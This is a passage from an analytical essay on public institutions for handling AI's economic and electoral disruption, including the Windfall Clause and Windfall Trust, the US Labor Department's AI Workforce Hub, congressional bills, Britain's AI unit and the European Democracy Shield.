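Yelizarova thinks the original clause is probably not enough. She writes that "profits are pliable" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest them, and can game a threshold or put off reaching it indefinitely.

O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and wanted signatories to report profits for the whole corporate group, so that a company could not avoid paying by booking its earnings in a subsidiary. But a company could still report little profit by spending its income on expansion every year. They also considered tying payments to a company's market value, which managers cannot push down without upsetting shareholders, but a company might then have to pay in a year when it made a loss. This could happen often, because investors value some AI companies highly while they are still losing money.

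Yelizarova offers three other sources of money and points out weaknesses in each. A public fund could take equity stakes in the companies most likely to gain from AI. Shares give a legal claim on future value and are harder to evade than a pledge on profits, but the fund would have to buy early and correctly guess whether the gains would go to laboratories, chipmakers, cloud providers or the firms that use AI. AI providers could instead require large customers that automate much of their workforce to pay into a global fund as a condition of access. This would reach companies that the clause does not cover, but it would work only if rival providers all enforced the rule, and any of them could win customers by dropping it. Governments could also tax capital income or the productivity gains from AI and send part of the revenue abroad. She expects coordination to be difficult, although governments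 might become more willing if job losses reduced consumer spending.

Taxes look the most practical of these because governments already have the power to collect them. They are much less promising as a source of money for people in other countries, since a government losing tax revenue from wages will face demands from its own unemployed first.

She uses history to justify working on the fund anyway. Industrial societies created pensions, public schools and social insurance after the old arrangements had failed, and 44 countries designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in 1944, after a depression and near the end of a war. She argues that if AI causes a similar crisis, it will matter whether someone has a draft ready. This is a good argument for research only if the draft fits the crisis that arrives.

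### From income fund to policy adviser

FLI said it was turning the project into a separate non-profit "as of late 2024". CSIS's podcast notes for *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* call the resulting organization a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects. Brown, its founder and chief executive, previously ran the Centre for Public Impact, which works on how governments operate.

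The trust's work now covers much more than a global fund. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policy proposals, from help after sudden job losses to responses to a permanent decline in the need for human labour. The trust also offers to work with governments and national non-profits on economic preparedness plans for individual countries, and it publishes a newsletter on AI economics every two weeks.

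The Windfall Trust also helps officials rehearse for AI's economic disruption. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thank the trust's experts for helping to design and run an IMF exercise in December 2025. Participants worked through two five-year scenarios, one in which firms adopted AI unevenly and one in which they adopted it rapidly. In both, governments risked losing tax revenue from wages just as they needed to spend more on support. The trust's *Brief #13* describes another workshop, at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, where participants considered a 2030 scenario in which economic growth had nearly doubled but underemployment had risen from 8% to 14%. They predicted more unrest and thought that retraining would fall short.

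In July 2026 the trust and Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, brought 46 people from AI laboratories, unions and other organisations to Washington. They looked for policies that would make sense whether AI's disruption was slow or fast. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports support in the American discussions for taxing wealth from AI, though not for any particular tax, and for easier access to unemployment insurance. Some participants resisted government ownership stakes in leading AI companies, an idea very similar to Yelizarova's equity proposal.

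The group also favoured universal services that do not depend on having a job, and wanted to build them out of Medicare and Social Security because there might be no time to set up new programmes. If disruption comes quickly, meeting FLI's demand for "well-resourced institutions" may require giving existing offices more money and wider duties. Many participants doubted that their proposals were large enough for the fast scenario.

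The Windfall Trust is the most substantial result of FLI's interest in institutions for coping with AI's disruption. It has staff and experience of working with the IMF, but its work is still research and advice. The income fund remains a proposal, and there is no windfall to distribute.

### Grants for designs and investigations

While the trust was still part of FLI, FLI also funded outside research on institutions. *Realising Aspirational Futures* (Jones, 2024) invited researchers to design global bodies for a world with no artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects, one, or several under supervision. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms human experts in non-physical tasks across many fields. Applicants had to explain how their design would reduce AI's risks and spread its benefits as widely as possible.

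Future of Life Institute (2024) announced sixteen grants of $15,000 each in July, six of them for institutional designs. These included a global agency to manage AGI projects, an international treaty against misaligned AGI, a network of publicly funded laboratories, and a "Fair Trade AI" scheme. Most of these would control AI or build it, and any help for people who lost work would be a by-product. The other ten grants were for studies of AI and development. One recipient, Andrés García-Suaza in Colombia, was to examine labour markets and poverty, which is closer to the seventh demand than most of the institutional designs.

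The six design grants totaled $90,000, or about half a percent of FLI's 2024 spending, which was $17.4 million according to its *Audited Financial Statements*. That is enough to fund some papers, but not the legal and financial planning that a working international body would need.

FLI put more money into the political half of the demand. *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, its call for proposals with deadlines in 2024, offered up to $4 million, and FLI later awarded grants to 13 projects. The programme's page does not state the total awarded, so the $4 million is best read as a ceiling. FLI lists one of the grants separately, in its entry *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), with a recommended amount of $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, the control of information and the military.

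Several of the projects could help existing institutions do their work:

- The Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI, is to write a framework for American competition authorities. It should tell them when to consider national security in a case against an AI company, which matters because a company might claim that breaking it up would help China.
- The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup are to extend their Digital Democracy tools to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.
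- Another team is to build an index of how far AI concentrates power under different kinds of government, including established democracies.

A competition authority or a newspaper could use this work soon after it appears, which is an advantage over a plan for a new world agency. FLI had also invited proposals on income redistribution. The closest project FLI describes is OpenMined's test of a system that would pay news organisations and other data owners each time an AI system queried their material. These payments could help a publisher but would do little for most people whose work AI replaces.

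### A request to the US Labor Department

In March 2025, FLI first named a government office to handle the economic half of the demand. Jason Van Beek, the institute's chief government affairs officer and a former adviser to the Republican senator John Thune, wrote FLI's response to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. That response, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), asks the Secretary of Labor to "establish and resource a national workforce monitoring initiative". The department would report regularly on how AI affects employment in each state, which sectors there are most at risk, and which states need urgent help.

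This is FLI's most concrete version of the demand, with a country, a responsible official and a task, but it lacks a budget. FLI also wanted the secretary to plan how to "mitigate" the effects on employment, but suggested no measures, so a state the department identified as needing urgent help would not know what help to expect.

FLI's proposed figures by state and sector could fail to show the fall in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, unless the Labor Department also broke them down by age and occupation. The administration's plan later included an AI Workforce Research Hub at the department, but that alone is not evidence that FLI's proposal caused it.

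FLI tailored its political case to President Trump, urging him to protect the presidency, which it called a cornerstone of American democracy, from "an out-of-control AI or rival authority". It also asked the competition authorities to stop a few technology companies from dominating AI, and wanted a ban on AI that can persuade people with superhuman skill. These measures might protect voters, but they are controls on AI and its makers, and FLI did not ask for help for election officials.

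### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In 2026 FLI turned to building a coalition. Faith groups, unions, conservative commentators and progressive organisations met in New Orleans in January to agree on a list of principles, which FLI published on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, names the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice among the supporters. FLI was also running an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million, twice the maximum it had offered for research on power concentration.

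On 9 March FLI also announced that Florida's governor had told state agencies to work with it on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. This came close to directly helping a public body deal with harm from AI. Both projects concern AI companion apps and have little to do with jobs or elections, but they show that FLI can develop practical tools with a government when the task is narrow.

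Two of the declaration's 33 principles take up the seventh demand most directly. One of them, "Shared Prosperity", holds that people should share AI's economic benefits broadly. It does not mention a tax, a fund or the Windfall Clause, which probably made it easier for Bannon and the unions to sign the same text. Signatories had to agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. In the polling Hardin reports, the most popular principles were human control of AI, with 83% support, and protection of children, with 77%, so those figures give little indication of whether Americans would pay for an income fund.

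The other principle, "Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions", requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in changing work, society and civic life. It rules out "unilateral corporate or government decree", which goes further than the letter's complaint about unelected technology leaders. But the declaration creates no body to apply it. If a large employer planned to replace half its staff with AI, the principle would not settle whether a legislature, a regulator or the workers should have a say, or what they could do if the employer went ahead.

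## Which public institutions now do this work?

The United States, Britain and the European Union have each given public bodies part of the work that FLI described in 2023. Here, a body counts as "well-resourced", FLI's term, if it has a mandate, a known budget, staff who understand both AI and the field they cover, and the power to act on what it finds. The mandate should preferably be in law, so that a new minister cannot quietly drop the work. Acting on findings could mean paying people, warning voters or changing a training programme. AI regulators and safety institutes are not included because they oversee AI systems and their makers.

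### What a capable system would need

In the same March 2025 consultation, Sam Manning also asked the Trump administration to track AI's effects on jobs. Manning studies the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. His submission, *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (Manning, 2025), gave a much fuller account than FLI's of what the government would need.

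The first need is faster and more detailed data. Manning wanted the Census Bureau to ask tens of thousands of firms every two weeks how they use AI and whether it has changed their hiring, as it had done for a few months from September 2023. He also wanted quarterly figures on how many people change occupations. The government tracks moves between industries, but those figures miss a claims clerk who becomes a receptionist at the same insurance company. Outside researchers would get secure remote access to government data instead of having to complete months of paperwork and, in some cases, travel to an approved building.

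The second need is a response that grows with the damage. Manning proposed that officials, employers and academics agree in advance on which figures to watch and what the government would do at each level. He also suggested an "automation adjustment assistance" programme for workers in high-risk occupations, partly modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supported Americans who lost jobs to foreign competition. To qualify for the trade programme, workers had to show that trade had contributed to their layoffs, and it is usually harder to show that AI did. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2022 and it stopped taking new groups of workers, so the United States had less of this kind of help when FLI wrote its letter than a year earlier.

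### The American research hub

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the Labor Department several of these tasks. The department's announcement listed an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would track AI adoption, job creation, displacement and wages, and plan for several scenarios. The department would also pay for rapid retraining of people who had lost jobs to AI and test new programs, possibly including routes into entry-level work, which would suit the young workers whose employment has fallen most. Only Congress can approve new money, so the department had to pay for the retraining from funds it already had.

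The Department of Labor's AI Workforce Hub did not open on time. In November 2025, Keith Sonderling, then the deputy secretary, announced in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* that the department planned to launch it in January. At the end of April, the department's chief innovation officer expected a launch in "the coming months" but could not name a date, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The department's *AI Workforce Hub* page, online by July, lists 41 founding partners but still says the hub "will be an R&D lab". The page gives no findings, budget or staff numbers.

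In late August, Sonderling, by then acting secretary, said that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies sharing data, and that the department would publish the findings. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) quotes him as saying that he turned to them because "the government does not have the data". Thirteen months after the plan, the hub had partners but had apparently published no results. The department had released other material, including an AI literacy framework and a portal that collects 42 existing datasets.

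Companies take part voluntarily, and The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns of selection bias. For example, a retailer that has just replaced its call centre with AI would have some of the most useful figures but a strong reason to keep them private. The partners include several firms that sell AI and job sites such as Indeed and LinkedIn. They also include some of ADP's competitors, but not ADP, which supplied the payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. No union is a partner, though the chief innovation officer told FedScoop that unions were a "really important stakeholder".

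The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the same department, produces less precise figures than it used to because fewer people and firms answer its surveys. In August 2025 Trump fired its commissioner after a weak jobs report, accusing her without evidence of rigging the numbers. That autumn, Erik Brynjolfsson and other experts urged the department to make data on AI and jobs a top priority, according to HR Brew's *DOL to tap Big Tech and others for AI workplace data*. The Senate confirmed a long-serving bureau economist as the new commissioner in August 2026, which should help, but the bureau's statisticians may still be nervous about publishing weak numbers after the firing.

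On the four tests, the hub has a mandate from the White House but not from Congress, and the department has not published the hub's budget or staffing. The hub can't pay anyone. The department has programmes that could respond, but Sonderling doubts that AI will cause widespread job losses and expects it to create new jobs. The administration is relying heavily on apprenticeships, with about 530,000 people enrolled, roughly half its target. Better data might change that choice, but no rule requires the administration to reconsider when the figures reach a certain level, as Manning's scheme would.

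The largest published sum is for a different programme with a confusingly similar structure. Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative* describes a proposal by the National Science Foundation and the Labor Department to spend up to $224 million, or about $4 million each, on as many as 56 state and territory "coordination hubs" that would help people and businesses learn to use AI. This could help people keep their jobs but would not replace lost wages.

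### The case that tracking is not enough

In *Trump’s AI Plan Promises Jobs, Not A Seat at the Table* (2025), Henry Wu, an AI governance researcher, objects to the whole approach. Wu argues that the hub would treat AI's impact as something to measure, when workers could help to shape it. With retraining, workers adjust to a decision their employer has already made. Wu wants them to have a say earlier, as Hollywood's writers and actors did when they negotiated limits on AI in their contracts. Wu cites a proposal from a labour centre at Harvard Law School that would require employers to bargain with unions before introducing AI.

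The objection resembles the one that Bender, Gebru and their co-authors made to FLI's letter, and it is right that statistics and training courses don't prevent layoffs. But bargaining also has gaps. Most American workers have no union, which Wu acknowledges by also asking for stronger protection for non-union staff. Graduates whom nobody has hired have no part in the bargaining, and existing employees could protect their own jobs by accepting a hiring freeze. Countries probably need both kinds of measure, and the Action Plan provides only one.

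### What Congress has proposed

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act is probably the most advanced bill in Congress on AI and jobs. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025 with sponsors from both parties. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), it would require the Labor Department to set up the hub, let it hire AI experts, and add questions about AI to federal surveys. This would help the hub meet two of the four tests, mandate and staff. The funding looks small. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists $7 million for one of the bill's programmes from 2026 to 2030, or about $1.4 million a year, and Congress would still have to vote to release it.

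A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on 29 July 2026. Most witnesses played down mass unemployment but worried about careers. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes hiring by skill, said companies that automate the demanding parts of jobs may lose the people who would have become their managers. Allwork.Space reported that the bill was still in committee after the hearing.

The bills differ in whom they would notice or help:

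| Bill | What it would do | Would it reach a graduate whom no firm has hired? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Put the hub in law, improve surveys, make employers disclose AI's role in mass layoffs | Perhaps in the surveys, but not in the layoff notices |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Publish what employers volunteer about their use of AI | Only if employers choose to report it |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make employers report layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining substantially due to AI | Yes, as an unfilled post, but with no payment |
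| Senator Ron Wyden's bill | Double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps | Generally no, because benefits require previous work |

The Conference Board describes the two reporting bills in the middle of the table, and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes Wyden's bill, which he introduced in October. Wyden's is the only one of the four that would give people money. But if firms stop hiring beginners while unemployment stays near 4%, as has happened so far, the extra weeks of benefits might never be triggered.

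Some states have moved faster, and three now require companies to disclose whether AI played a part in layoffs, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Without such rules, the public depends on what employers choose to announce. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of all the cuts it recorded. That total could be too high or too low, because employers may blame AI to impress investors or avoid mentioning it to protect their reputations.

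None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills on various subjects cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Britain's unit and its benefits system

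Britain announced its AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026, the month the American hub was due to open. The unit works across government departments, monitors AI's effect on the labour market and advises ministers on when to act. Its panel of outside experts includes trade unionists, which partly answers Wu's complaint, though advising is much weaker than bargaining. The unit has no basis in statute, so ministers could close it without legislation.

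The larger difference between the two countries is in an older institution, Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. American unemployment insurance generally requires a previous job, but Universal Credit does not, so a graduate with little saved who has never been hired can usually claim it. The payment is low, less than £350 a month for a single person under 25 before any help with rent, and nobody designed it with AI in mind. But it has a legal mandate, a budget, staff in every region and the power to pay, so on the four tests it is a stronger coping institution than either country's AI unit.

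### Money from the companies

AI companies now fund much of the American work on AI's economic effects. Kelly Education reports that RAISE US, the retraining non-profit that Gina Raimondo helped to found, wants to raise $1 billion and had more than half of it at its launch in June 2026, with Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation as its main technology partners. Raimondo also co-chairs a commission on AI and work with Paul Ryan, a former Speaker of the House, and Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* invites companies to help pay for it. A third group, which the chipmaker NVIDIA runs with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, made 19 recommendations in December, including help for workers displaced by AI and an "AI Prosperity Fund", but EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) notes that the group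 specified no amount for the fund. These companies have a plain conflict of interest, because they profit when employers adopt AI, and retraining costs them far less than a tax on their profits or limits on what employers may automate. Funders can have an effect without suppressing anything, by paying for work on the remedies they prefer. However, RAISE US helped to produce the estimate of missing white-collar jobs, which is unflattering to its backers. It would be safest for companies to pay while a public body chose the questions and published the data.

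NVIDIA and SCSP are also among the hub's 41 founding partners. In December, their task force proposed a new partnership on AI and labour data, led by the Labor Department and run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The two partners would have had little reason to propose this if the hub were already doing the work well.

### Protecting elections

Europe and the United States moved in opposite directions in 2025 on FLI's call for institutions to cope with AI's disruption of democracy. On 12 November, the European Commission presented its European Democracy Shield, a plan to protect elections, the media and public debate. The plan's main new institution was to be a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU bodies and national governments would share warnings about foreign information campaigns and learn from one another's responses.

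The Commission made participation in the centre voluntary for member states. As designed, the centre could warn a government about a forged video but could not order its removal or investigate a disputed result. The Commission can fine large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, but it already had that power and uses it as a regulator. It has also proposed about €8.6 billion for culture, media and civil society from 2028 to 2034, which would cover far more than the centre. Governments and the European Parliament still need to approve that money.

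The United States already had bodies of this kind and closed or cut several of them within a few months:

- In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated covert foreign campaigns.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. It also ended about $10 million a year in support for a non-profit, which included money for a network that warned local election offices about threats.
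- In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, the successor to its Global Engagement Center.
- In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that other offices would take over the main functions of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on the subject.

The administration mainly argued that such work had led officials to press social media companies to censor Americans. That is a serious charge against a government office, and a good reason to strictly limit what officials may ask of a platform. It is a weaker argument for cutting the network for election offices, which dealt mainly with cyberattacks. A county clerk with two employees is unlikely to detect an intrusion by a foreign intelligence service without help.

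These units were stronger than the planned European centre in one respect, because FBI agents can open criminal investigations and the centre could not. The bureau can still do so without a dedicated team. But the units dealt with foreign governments, so a fake made by an American campaign, or a chatbot that favoured its owner's candidate, would mostly have been outside their remit. The cuts therefore removed a defence against foreign AI-assisted interference, and the United States had never built much of a federal defence against the domestic kind.

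### Whether the letter had any influence

The documents that set up the American hub do not cite the pause letter. The Department of Labor traces the Action Plan to a January 2025 executive order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and presents its goal as American dominance in AI, which is close to the opposite of a pause. Neither Sonderling's article on the hub nor the hub's own page mentions the letter.

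Several of the other bodies are older than the letter. The Global Engagement Center dates from 2016, the FBI task force from 2017, the cybersecurity agency from 2018 and the Foreign Malign Influence Center from 2022. Russia's interference in the 2016 US election led to most of that work. The Democracy Shield came after the letter, but it also has more immediate causes. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised it in 2024 as a response to foreign interference, and that December Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok.

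The hub is the institution FLI is most likely to have influenced, because FLI had asked for something similar four months earlier. But the White House received more than 10,000 comments in that consultation, and Manning's was among those making a similar request. The department's summary of the hub's duties omits the state-by-state reports that set FLI's version apart. This proves little, since the government might well have borrowed FLI's design and dropped the reports, but there is also no positive evidence that it borrowed the design.

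The letter did have a documented influence in the European Parliament. In April 2023, a group of members working on the EU's AI Act, which would regulate powerful AI systems, answered FLI's warnings about those systems with a public letter calling for a world summit on AI.

The letter's call for institutions is so general that its influence is nearly impossible to detect. It gives officials nothing specific to copy, and almost any labour survey or election office would fit it. The letter may still have made politicians more willing to listen to detailed proposals from others. To show that, a historian would need drafts, correspondence or the recollections of the officials who wrote the plans.
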